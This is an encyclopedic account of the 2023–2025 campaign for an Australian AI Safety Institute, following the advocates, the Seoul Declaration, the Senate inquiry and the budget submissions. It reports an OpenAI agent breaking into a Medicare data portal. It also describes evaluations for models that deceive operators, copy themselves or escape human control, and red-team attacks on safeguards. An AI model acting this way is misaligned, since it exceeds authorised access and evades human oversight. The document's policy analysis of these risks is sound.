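# The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute and its 2025 announcement

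## What an AI safety institute is, and who could create one in Australia

The Australian AI Safety Institute (the Institute) is a federal government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI), studies its risks and advises ministers, agencies and regulators about them. The Australian Government announced it on 25 November 2025 and placed it inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department). A small group of researchers, charities and politicians had been pressing for such a body since 2023. It is not obvious how much their campaign contributed, because ministers had other reasons to act. Allied governments were founding similar institutes at the time, and in May 2024 Australia signed an international declaration that supported them.

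### What an institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the government. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The first two institutes, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, and Japan soon followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes all three as technical institutions within government that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy at large, and no regulatory powers.

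The British institute became the model for later ones. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the job of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its core task is evaluation, a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government named four initial areas for evaluation. Testers would check whether a model makes it easier for someone to commit a cyberattack or acquire a chemical or biological weapon. They would test the model's safeguards by attacking them, both by hand and with automated tools. They would look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. They would also study effects on society, including manipulation and biased outputs, partly after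 release and from usage data and incident reports.

AI companies run many of these tests themselves. The UK government argued that a public body was still needed because developers' own safety work followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only a government can run tests that bear on national security. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice about a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which details matter, and governments guard those details closely.

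The same ministers acknowledged that testing has limits. An evaluation can miss some of a model's capabilities, and a model that passes may still have safeguards that fail later. The British institute would therefore not certify any system as "safe", and it would have no say over whether a company released one. Its results would serve as an early warning to governments and companies, who would decide what to do.

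IAPS also reports complaints that the early institutes specialise too narrowly, at the expense of subjects such as fairness or national competitiveness, and that they duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. It reports a further worry that the institutes' closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. That closeness is hard to avoid, because an institute without legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees.

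### How an institute differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute can ask companies to cooperate but, unlike a regulator, cannot compel them or penalise them for refusing. The UK government wrote that its new institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Leading companies had pledged to give the institute's predecessor access to their models, and the government said it would seek the same arrangement for the institute. The Australian institute works in a similar way. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it collaborates with frontier AI companies on safety and security under memorandums of understanding, which normally have no legal force. It also gives technical advice to Australia's existing regulators.

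The eSafety Commissioner is a regulator rather than a safety institute. Australia created the office in 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. Some of the commissioner's powers already cover AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025, lists enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 among the government's tools against AI-related harm. A company that breaches such a code risks a penalty, whereas it can legally refuse a safety institute's request to test its model.

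The European Union's AI Office combines some of the work of a safety institute with that of a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and it can demand information from model developers and impose sanctions on them.

The distinction matters in Australia because advocates wanted both an institute and an Australian AI Act. The Act would have placed mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, meaning binding duties such as testing and risk management for those who develop or deploy it. A government can agree to an institute while refusing an Act, and the Australian Government did roughly that for about a year.

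The government changed course in November 2026 and proposed a separate AI safety regulator. An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal that June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Under the plan, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Institute would independently assess AI models, and the regulator would penalise companies that refuse those assessments, breach their safety obligations or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which examined the government's handling of the breach, had urged it to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. An institute can request such reports, but compelling companies to file them requires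 a law and someone to enforce it.

### The British original and the two summits

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the UK government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. That was shortly before the Bletchley summit, although accounts often present the institute as a product of the summit. The government formally launched it on 2 November, the summit's second day, according to its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

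The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and Australia, took part, along with the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm and agreed to support an international network of research on its safety.

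South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the main text, the Seoul Declaration, which has an annexed statement on cooperation in safety science. The signatories backed the creation of AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and Australian advocates later pressed their government to honour its signature.

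The Seoul summit also led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute lists ten members, including Australia, which therefore belonged to the network for a year before it announced an institute of its own. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said that Australia would join and that the Department itself would coordinate the work across the country's AI researchers and companies. Advocates of an institute could point out that Australia was a member without one, while officials could answer that the country was already taking part.

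Some of these institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Donelan's, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the change to a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

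Two months later, The Strategist's opinion article *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) took much the same view and suggested that "security" might suit an Australian institute too. That is fair for weapons and loss of control, but less so for bias, which the 2023 founding paper had listed as something to test and the 2025 announcement explicitly excluded.

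The International Network also dropped "safety" from its name, though Australia kept the word in the name of its own body. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

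### Who decides in Canberra

An Australian minister can open a new office inside an existing department without an Act of Parliament. The minister needs the agreement of senior colleagues, some staff and budget funding. A regulator's power to demand documents or impose fines has to come from a statute passed by both houses of Parliament. This is part of the reason an institute was the easier request. It also explains why advocates focused on the industry minister, the Treasury and the parliamentary committees that could put pressure on both.

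The industry minister is the cabinet member responsible for industry and science, which for most of this period included AI policy. The Department is the minister's ministry, and its public servants draft policy, run consultations and represent Australia in bodies such as the International Network. It also houses the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, so the Institute shares a department with a body that works to increase use of the technology.

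Ed Husic became minister for industry and science in 2022, when Anthony Albanese's Labor Party won office. He consulted the public on mandatory guardrails and kept arguing for an AI Act after he lost the post in May 2025. Labor won a second term that month, and Tim Ayres, a senator and former union official, replaced him. Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. Both were still in office in July 2026, when the government created an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to implement new national AI standards. According to the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government expected to legislate those standards in early 2027.

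Outsiders have a few formal ways to reach these people. The Senate, the upper house, can set up a committee to investigate a subject. Labor has had no majority there, so an inquiry can go ahead even if the government opposes it. A committee invites written submissions from anyone, questions witnesses in public and reports with recommendations. The government can ignore the recommendations, though it usually has to explain why eventually. Senate committees also hold estimates hearings several times a year, in which senators question public servants about spending and staffing. Facts about a small new office often first become public at these hearings.

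The federal government sets its spending on a yearly calendar. Over the summer the Treasury, the economics ministry, invites pre-budget submissions, in which any person or organisation can propose a measure and estimate its cost. The treasurer then delivers the budget, usually in May, although in 2025 it came in March, ahead of the election. In December the government publishes the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (MYEFO), which updates the forecasts and records spending decisions made since the budget. Advocates who missed one round could try again within months, and several did. The government funded the Institute in the December 2025 MYEFO.

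### The advocates

Good Ancestors, a charity led by Greg Sadler and formerly called Good Ancestors Policy, did most of the organising for the campaign. From July 2023, experts and members of the public signed joint letters to the government under the name Australians for AI Safety. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) is a research centre on the law and policy of new technology. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives from Perth, took up the request in Parliament.

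Good Ancestors coordinated the letters from Australians for AI Safety, and Sadler has spoken publicly for both groups. A letter from one and a submission from the other are so closely linked that they are weak evidence of two separate constituencies, however many people signed. But the signatories were often independent researchers with their own views.

Groups outside the AI safety field also called for an institute before the government announced one. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, they included the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. The Business Council in particular had access to ministers that a small charity lacks.

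## The first calls in 2023 and the Seoul promise of May 2024

Campaigners welcomed the government's November 2025 announcement of the Institute as a response to calls "dating back to 2023" (Australians for AI Safety, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). They had written to ministers in 2023, but did not request an institute in their first joint letter. The closest proposals were for a laboratory or an advisory body. Advocates later argued that Australia had also promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers came to agree, although the documents Australia signed there contain no such promise.

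### The letter to Ed Husic

The campaign began with a public consultation. On 1 June 2023 the government released a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, and took comments until 26 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI* reported that the government wanted views on both voluntary tools and principles and enforceable laws and standards. Australia's Chief Scientist had written a companion report on generative AI, which produces text and images.

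Shortly before the deadline, a new website called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, lists the letter's four requests. The signatories asked Husic to recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm or even threaten humanity's survival, to address these uncertain risks alongside known ones, to work with other countries on international governance, and to support AI safety research. Dynamic Business, an Australian business news site, added that they had Australian universities in mind for the research.

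The signatories included organisations and individual experts. One of the experts, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI and machine learning at Deakin University, wanted AI companies to be more open and stressed the need to understand new models before they are widely released.

The letter was partly a protest. Husic had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "darkly negative", and Greg Sadler, the group's spokesperson, complained that the minister had not acted despite growing evidence of harm from AI. Campaigners also disliked the discussion paper. Bridget Loughhead, who had taken part in a forum on AI in Melbourne, told Dynamic Business that the 42-page paper never mentioned AI safety. Its title included the word "safe", so she presumably meant safety in the campaigners' sense, which includes the risk of people losing control of a powerful system.

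Someone involved in the letter was blunter in a reply to the forum post, writing that if nothing changed, Australia was certain to be "a skeptical voice in any multilateral negotiations" on AI, and that its influence in the region meant this would do real damage. Within four months, Husic signed an international declaration on AI risk for Australia at Bletchley Park, so either the forecast was too pessimistic or the government changed its mind quickly.

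Good Ancestors also ran workshops in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere to help people write their own submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time of the forum post. Roughly three quarters said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70 per cent said they probably would not have done so without the workshop. If they followed through, the workshops produced perhaps two or three dozen extra submissions, a small but noticeable share of the more than 500 the government received.

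### Who asked for a national body in 2023

None of the letter's four requests is for an institute. The idea of a national body came up in the publicity around the letter. Dynamic Business and a radio item by Mulheron (2023), which aired on 21 July, noted that Australia had yet to propose a national AI safety laboratory. Both pointed to Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation develops testing tools. Their wording is so similar that both probably drew on the campaign's media release.

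In its own submission to the consultation, Good Ancestors explicitly asked the government to fund safety research, improve AI expertise among officials and establish "an Australian AI lab to assess and build safe AI models", according to Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI*. The core work of an AI safety institute is assessing models, not building them, and a lab that also built them would have been much more expensive.

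People in the campaign remembered its first request differently. Yanni Kyriacos, a Sydney campaigner who had signed the letter, later told politicians that Australians for AI Safety had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)". Kyriacos may have been thinking of the submissions made alongside the letter.

A clearer version followed in Good Ancestors Policy's submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) urged the state to work with other governments on "a national laboratory for AI safety, modelled on international best practice", which the state would then use to check and monitor the AI systems in use there. The inquiry received the submission on 18 October, eight days before the British Prime Minister announced the UK's institute.

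Australians could hardly have asked for an "AI safety institute" in July 2023, because no government had yet founded one. The Good Ancestors submissions support the claim that advocates were asking for a national testing body that year, but the joint letter does not. By 2024 more than 40 experts were asking a Senate inquiry for an "AI Safety Institute", according to Australian Manufacturing's *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*.

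### The Gradient Institute's argument

The Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit that researches and audits AI systems, made a more technical case in the same consultation. Its submission, also titled *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* like the discussion paper (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), distinguished the risks of using AI from those of developing it.

The risks of using an AI system depend on the setting. A bank's fraud detector may flag too many honest customers, but it cannot recommend a dangerous diet. McCalman and colleagues thought existing regulators could handle most of these risks with some guidance and updated laws. They criticised the government's idea of sorting AI systems into risk tiers with preset controls for each, because a single risk level would not show which controls a system needed. For example, a system might be very likely to discriminate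 unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation.

Developing a model creates risks before anyone puts it to a particular use. Developers make general-purpose models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, which can produce abilities that nobody designed. Some of these may be dangerous, such as the ability to help a user make a chemical weapon. Testers may miss them before release, and a user's prompt may later trigger one. According to McCalman and colleagues, the discussion paper neither acknowledged nor addressed this risk.

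Good Ancestors made a similar point to New South Wales in October. It proposed adding a "second axis" to the state's risk assessments, for dangers that come from the AI system itself, regardless of its use. As evidence, it cited an exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. That is alarming, but without a comparison group that had only a search engine, such an exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added.

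McCalman and colleagues wanted the developers of frontier models to prove that their products were safe before release, as the makers of medicines and genetically modified organisms already must. They accepted that one country could not manage this alone, since a pandemic or a cyberattack would cross borders. So they asked Australia to invest in safety standards that other countries could also use, and to lead an international agreement, for instance by sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations.

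At home, they recommended one group of experts to help existing regulators deal with AI and another to follow frontier research and advise ministers, and said the government could combine the two. The Institute that Australia eventually got also advises regulators and ministers. But the body they proposed might also "create and potentially enforce regulation for frontier model development", which would have made it a regulator.

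### Bletchley and the months after it

In *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, written for the Bletchley summit, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) called for a small international organisation, rather than a national body, to set minimum safety standards for frontier AI and certify that each country's rules met them. They thought Australia could help broker it because the country had AI expertise but less commercial interest in the outcome than the United States, China or Europe. They also worried that the big AI companies, which had helped shape the summit, would use it to protect their lead and avoid liability.

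Husic and the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, represented Australia at the summit in November 2023. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic said there were "real and understandable concerns" about the technology and that developers should build safety in from the start. His tone had changed since the "darkly negative" remark. He said Australia would share expertise with the new British institute, but did not mention an Australian one. He also said that Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, would join the panel overseeing an international report on frontier AI.

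In an undated email to politicians, written after the Bletchley summit, Kyriacos said the government had committed there to a "national or regional AI safety body" and should now deliver one. Husic's announcement contains no such commitment. A reader congratulated Kyriacos on having interested the assistant minister for defence in an AI safety institute. If true, this would be an early sign of support inside the government, but the account is second-hand and doesn't cover what the minister did next.

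In January 2024 the Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, which partly answered the Gradient Institute's criticism. The government recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models, and said it would work with other countries on testing them. This is hard to credit to any one submission, because the Bletchley summit had meanwhile put frontier models on every participating government's agenda. The immediate plans were modest: voluntary safety standards, voluntary labels for AI-generated material and an advisory body.

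Two months later, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, proposed an "AI safety lab" with enough technical skill to audit or monitor the most advanced systems. They listed a dedicated AI regulator separately, a division that advocates kept to from then on. The Gradient Institute had been willing to put advice and enforcement in one body. The year before, Good Ancestors had wanted the laboratory to build models too, but the new proposal left that out. The British institute, which by then was testing models and leaving regulation to others, probably influenced the change.

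Noetel and colleagues had surveyed 1,141 Australians in January and February 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Eighty-six per cent wanted a new government body for AI regulation and governance, comparable to the agency that approves medicines. The second figure is evidence of public support for a regulator, but not for a testing laboratory. One of the researchers, Alexander Saeri, had a connection to the campaign. The forum post about the July 2023 letter had named him as a contact, with a Good Ancestors email address.

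### What Australia signed in Seoul

National leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annexed Statement of Intent by video on 21 May 2024. Only the declaration's fourth paragraph mentions AI safety institutes. In the text that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published, the signatories "support existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions".

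The annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is no stronger in its wording. Its signatories "commend the collective work to create or expand" public or government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", and declare a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

These words do not oblige a signatory to found an institute. A government can support and commend other countries' efforts without starting its own, and one that wanted to act on the fourth paragraph could choose a research programme or some other institution. The next day, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and Chile, signed a further statement with the same flexibility. They planned to share good practice and test data through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", which let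 countries without an institute sign.

Advocates could fairly reply that the signatories meant to do practical work. The Statement of Intent covers sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building joint evaluations. A country with no technical staff can contribute little to this work, so an institute was a sensible way for Australia to act on the statement's aims. That is a good argument for creating one, but Australia did not promise to do so by signing.

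Government accounts from the time fit the narrower reading. The UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* described a commitment to work together on a network. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that the country would join, but did not mention a new national body. It presented the network as part of the government's wider effort to make AI safe in high-risk settings and leave low-risk uses largely alone.

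### How a statement of support became a promise

Campaigners described Seoul in stronger terms a year later. The April 2025 article in The Strategist, which also promoted the campaign's latest open letter, referred to Australia's "commitment under the Seoul Declaration to create" an institute. In May, Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) stated that Husic himself had "promised at the Seoul AI Summit that Australia would create an AI Safety Institute". Husic may have said something like this in Seoul, outside the signed texts, but the Department's report on the summit, which would be expected to mention it, does not.

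In November 2025 the government adopted the campaigners' version of what Australia had promised in Seoul. At the ministers' press conference, the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, likewise called it a commitment that Australia had signed up to in May 2024. Their written statement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton 2025), was more careful, mentioning the International Network but no promise made in Seoul. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) was also closer to the documents when it welcomed the decision, referring to a 2024 commitment to join the network.

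Campaigners had sent their letter to Ayres on his first day in the job, and their account of Seoul was public from then on. This does not prove he took the idea from them, since ministers had their own reason to like it. It let them present a new spending decision as keeping a promise.

### Was Australia the only signatory without an institute?

Advocates also claimed that Australia was "the only signatory to the declaration that has yet to meet its commitments", as The Strategist's article put it. Australians for AI Safety repeated the claim in May 2025, and by November it had appeared in the press as fact. InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) described Australia as the only signatory "without an institute".

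When the ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, the UK government named institutes in only four of the countries: the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, listed the same four and added the EU's AI Office, which has a unit for safety. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported that South Korea, the summit's co-host, was still planning its institute. Later in 2024, the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, counted Canada among the countries with an institute.

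| Signatory | At the signing, May 2024 | When campaigners made the claim, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Institute | Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute |
| United States | Institute | Institute |
| Japan | Institute | Institute |
| Singapore | Institute | Institute |
| Canada | Institute planned | Institute |
| South Korea | Institute planned | Institute |
| European Union | AI Office with a safety unit | AI Office with a safety unit |
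| France | None | National institute for AI evaluation and security, announced in early 2025 |
| Germany | None | Apparently no national institute |
| Italy | None | Apparently no national institute |
| Australia | None; the Department coordinated | None; the Department coordinated |

Germany and Italy complicate the claim. Neither appears to have had a national AI safety institute in April 2025, and neither was itself a member of the International Network. The EU's AI Office arguably covered them, since both are member states. But the AI Office is partly a regulator, and it counts only if "other relevant institutions" count. By that generous standard, Australia could have cited its own Department, which already represented it in the network but had no dedicated team for testing frontier models.

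So the word "only" is probably wrong if each signatory needed a national institute, and debatable if other bodies were enough. The claim does hold outside the European Union, where Australia was the only signatory without an institute by the end of 2024.

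## The case put to Parliament and Treasury, June 2024 to January 2025

After the Seoul summit, the campaign had a specific request and an international declaration to cite. Over the next eight months, advocates took the request to a Senate inquiry, Parliament's intelligence and security committee, and the Treasury, adjusting their argument for each. They warned senators about dangerous models and Australia falling behind its allies, and warned the security committee about cyberattacks. Their case to the Treasury was mainly about economic growth.

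### The Senate inquiry

The Senate created its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its terms of reference covered how Australians were taking up AI, what it could do for industry, and harms such as bias, error, threats to democracy and damage to the environment. They did not mention frontier AI, but they included other countries' approaches to reducing AI risks, which allowed supporters to argue for an institute.

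Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee. The other members were a second Labor senator, two from the Coalition (the conservative opposition), David Shoebridge of the Greens and David Pocock, an independent who represents Canberra. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September, according to its final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

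More than 40 experts signed a joint submission from Australians for AI Safety asking for an AI safety institute. The group had not asked for one in its July 2023 letter. According to its August 2024 media release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the signatories wrote that Australia was not yet in a position to learn from other countries' work on AI safety or to contribute to it. They argued that it would be too dangerous for a country to wait for an accident and learn from it when AI systems "approach or surpass human-level capabilities".

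Good Ancestors' own, longer submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, lists three functions for an institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research on the safety of frontier AI, and working with similar bodies abroad. These are close to the British institute's functions and narrower than those of the laboratory that Good Ancestors had proposed in 2023. An institute could warn that a chatbot helps people design a pathogen, but it could not stop anyone from buying the materials to make one. The charity addressed that danger separately by asking the government to change the import rules for biological goods so that suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

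### The hearing of 16 August

Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors gave evidence in Canberra on 16 August 2024, alongside Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence. Pour's start-up tests frontier models for AI companies and governments, looking for abilities that could help with cyberattacks, bioterrorism or election manipulation.

Sadler's most useful point was that the work should sit in a separate institute rather than in the existing National AI Centre. The centre's job was to get businesses to use AI, and Sadler told senators "you can see why they have that competing requirement with safety". Sadler wanted an institute like Britain's, with staff whose only task was to think about the risks of the next generation of models. The government later created a separate body, though the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the centre as a close partner that turns the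 Institute's findings into practical guidance for business.

In the campaign's media release, Pour made a starker case, warning that the next models could pose grave risks to public safety and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the government did nothing. Pour also predicted that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". Harmony Intelligence would belong to that industry, so Pour had a commercial interest in the proposal as well as relevant expertise.

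Microsoft also supported an institute, though a large AI company risks little by endorsing a body without legal powers. Lee Hickin, who led the company's AI policy work in Asia, told the committee that there was "not just a need, but a value" in Australia joining other countries' institutes. He described them as investing in learning, development and skills, a gentler description than Sadler's or Pour's.

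Of the senators, Pocock took the most interest. After witnesses described what Canada and the UK spent on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me." According to Australians for AI Safety, Pocock also complained that Husic kept setting up temporary expert groups and had taken no steps towards a lasting institute. Husic's AI Expert Group, appointed in February 2024, did have a term of only a few months. The May 2024 budget included money for a permanent advisory body to succeed it, but that body would have advised on policy for high-risk AI rather than tested models.

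The campaign also adopted its stronger reading of the Seoul Declaration during this period. In the August media release, it said that Australia and the other participants had "committed" to create or expand AI safety institutes.

### What the committee recommended

The committee was due to report in September but obtained an extension to 26 November to see whether AI disrupted the American presidential election. It made 13 recommendations, none of them for an institute.

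The Australian Senate committee mentioned an AI safety institute in one sentence, in a passage on auditing. The Kingston AI Group, an association of Australian AI professors, had proposed a national body to audit AI systems and hold companies to the claims they make about their products. The committee noted that other participants also supported an oversight body, "such as an AI safety institute", which might evaluate models. The footnotes name Sadler and six submitters, including Australians for AI Safety, the IT company Infosys and a national research centre on automated decision-making. The request therefore had some support beyond the campaign, but the committee's loose wording makes it hard to tell who wanted an institute and who wanted another kind of oversight body.

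The committee was more receptive to Good Ancestors' evidence than to its proposal. It cited the charity on what Australia had agreed to at Bletchley and on a survey in which mandatory audits before release were the public's second most popular priority. It also accepted that frontier models might be able to design chemical weapons or evade human control.

But the committee concluded from these dangers that Australia needed a law. Its first recommendation was a dedicated AI Act covering the whole economy, and its third was that the Act should explicitly treat general-purpose models as high-risk. An Act was the larger of the advocates' two requests, and the only one the committee adopted.

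The committee did not explain why it passed over an institute, but its dealings with the technology companies may be part of the reason. Senators had asked Amazon, Google and Meta what personal data they used to train their models, and complained that the companies answered evasively or not at all. Meta, for example, would not say whether it had used private messages. This gave the committee good reason to prefer binding duties to a testing body that would depend on the companies' goodwill.

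Only Senator Pocock formally recommended anything like an institute. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), he supported all of the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go further. He quoted Sadler's evidence at length and asked the government to fund "a national AI safety centre" in the next federal budget.

None of the other senators who wrote separately took up the idea. The Australian Greens asked for a national AI strategy and for measures on creative workers' contracts, automated decisions and data centres. In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" but regarded an AI Act as a last resort, for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They worried about productivity and cited a forecast that AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the economy.

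### The government's reply, sixteen months later

The Australian Government (2026) did not respond formally until 1 April 2026, after it had announced and funded the Institute. Its reply described that decision and grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one.

The government gave a single answer to Pocock's request for a safety centre and the committee's request for an AI Act. It would continue to rely on existing laws, and the Institute would help ministers and regulators keep those laws up to date but "will not be a regulator". About nine months after the March 2025 budget, Pocock therefore got roughly what he had asked for, while the committee's majority did not get its Act.

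This is weak evidence that the inquiry led to the Institute. The government did not credit the committee or its witnesses with the idea, and a formal response has to list any government action that fits the recommendations. The inquiry did put the proposal on the public record, with a named senator supporting it.

Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space and had written to the inquiry in 2024, welcomed the Institute but criticised the government's response to the inquiry. *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* objects that the government ignored both the misuse of very capable models and the risk of losing control of them. Jay is right that the response does not discuss loss of control, but overstates the objection about misuse, because the government did mention a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology, although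 it gave no details. Jay also thought the Institute had been slow to arrive and that its budget was too small for the risks.

### A founding member with no institute

On 21 November 2024, just before the Senate committee was due to report, Australia became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Officials and technical experts from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch it. The U.S. Department of Commerce, one of the hosts, announced the results of a first joint test of AI models and more than US$11 million for research on AI-generated content.

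Australia did not need an AI safety institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. The European Commission fitted the second description through its AI Office, as did Australia through the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which represented the country.

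The distinction was easy to miss. TIME listed Australia among the countries whose AI safety institutes had joined the network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also described the project as a network of institutes and counted Australia among its initial members.

The mission statement also called the members "technical organisations", a term that did not fit the Department of Industry, Science and Resources well, since its staff mostly write policy and run programmes. To make up for this, the Department brought in outsiders. It says Australia later led work with Canada on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content. CSIRO, the University of New South Wales, a security company and the Gradient Institute, which had lobbied the government on frontier AI in 2023, made the technical contributions to one of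 the network's joint tests.

So Australia could do useful work in the network without an institute, which weakens the claim that it needed one to take part. The arrangement was less suited to long-term or confidential work. Outside researchers assembled for one test are a poor substitute for permanent staff with security clearances, whom AI companies might trust with an unreleased model and intelligence agencies might trust with classified information.

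### A security argument for the same body

In October 2024 the government sent Parliament a package of cyber security bills, and the Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security opened an inquiry into them. *Cyber Security Legislative Package* describes the submission by the charity Good Ancestors, which proposed three changes to the bills and their supporting documents, such as naming AI systems among the critical data assets that the law protects. The charity also made four broader requests, including one for an institute to evaluate models and warn policymakers about dangerous capabilities in advance.

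Good Ancestors argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a system that the defender has to secure completely. It cited research in which GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of a set of "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that many organisations have yet to fix. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had managed only basic attacks. The charity warned that within the next term of government, people with little skill might be able to send out thousands of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

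That term was about a year old when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026. Good Ancestors had in mind a swarm of amateur attackers, but its warning about AI agents and Australian systems was sound. Of the three arguments advocates used in these months, the security argument also fits an institute best, because measuring how well a model can attack computers is a core part of such bodies' work.

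### The economic argument

Good Ancestors sent the Treasury a pre-budget submission in January 2025. Treasury officials compare proposals by cost and benefit, so the charity presented an institute as a way to make Australia richer. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and much depends on how fast people adopt it. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, put the difference between slow and fast adoption at 156 per cent.
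2. Australians are more worried about AI safety than people in any other country, with 69 per cent expressing concern, and lack of trust is the main thing holding adoption back.
3. An institute would address those worries, so people would adopt safe AI sooner.
4. An institute would also help Australia win part of the world market for AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. That market could reach $276 billion by 2030, a figure that the campaign's earlier media release gives in US dollars.

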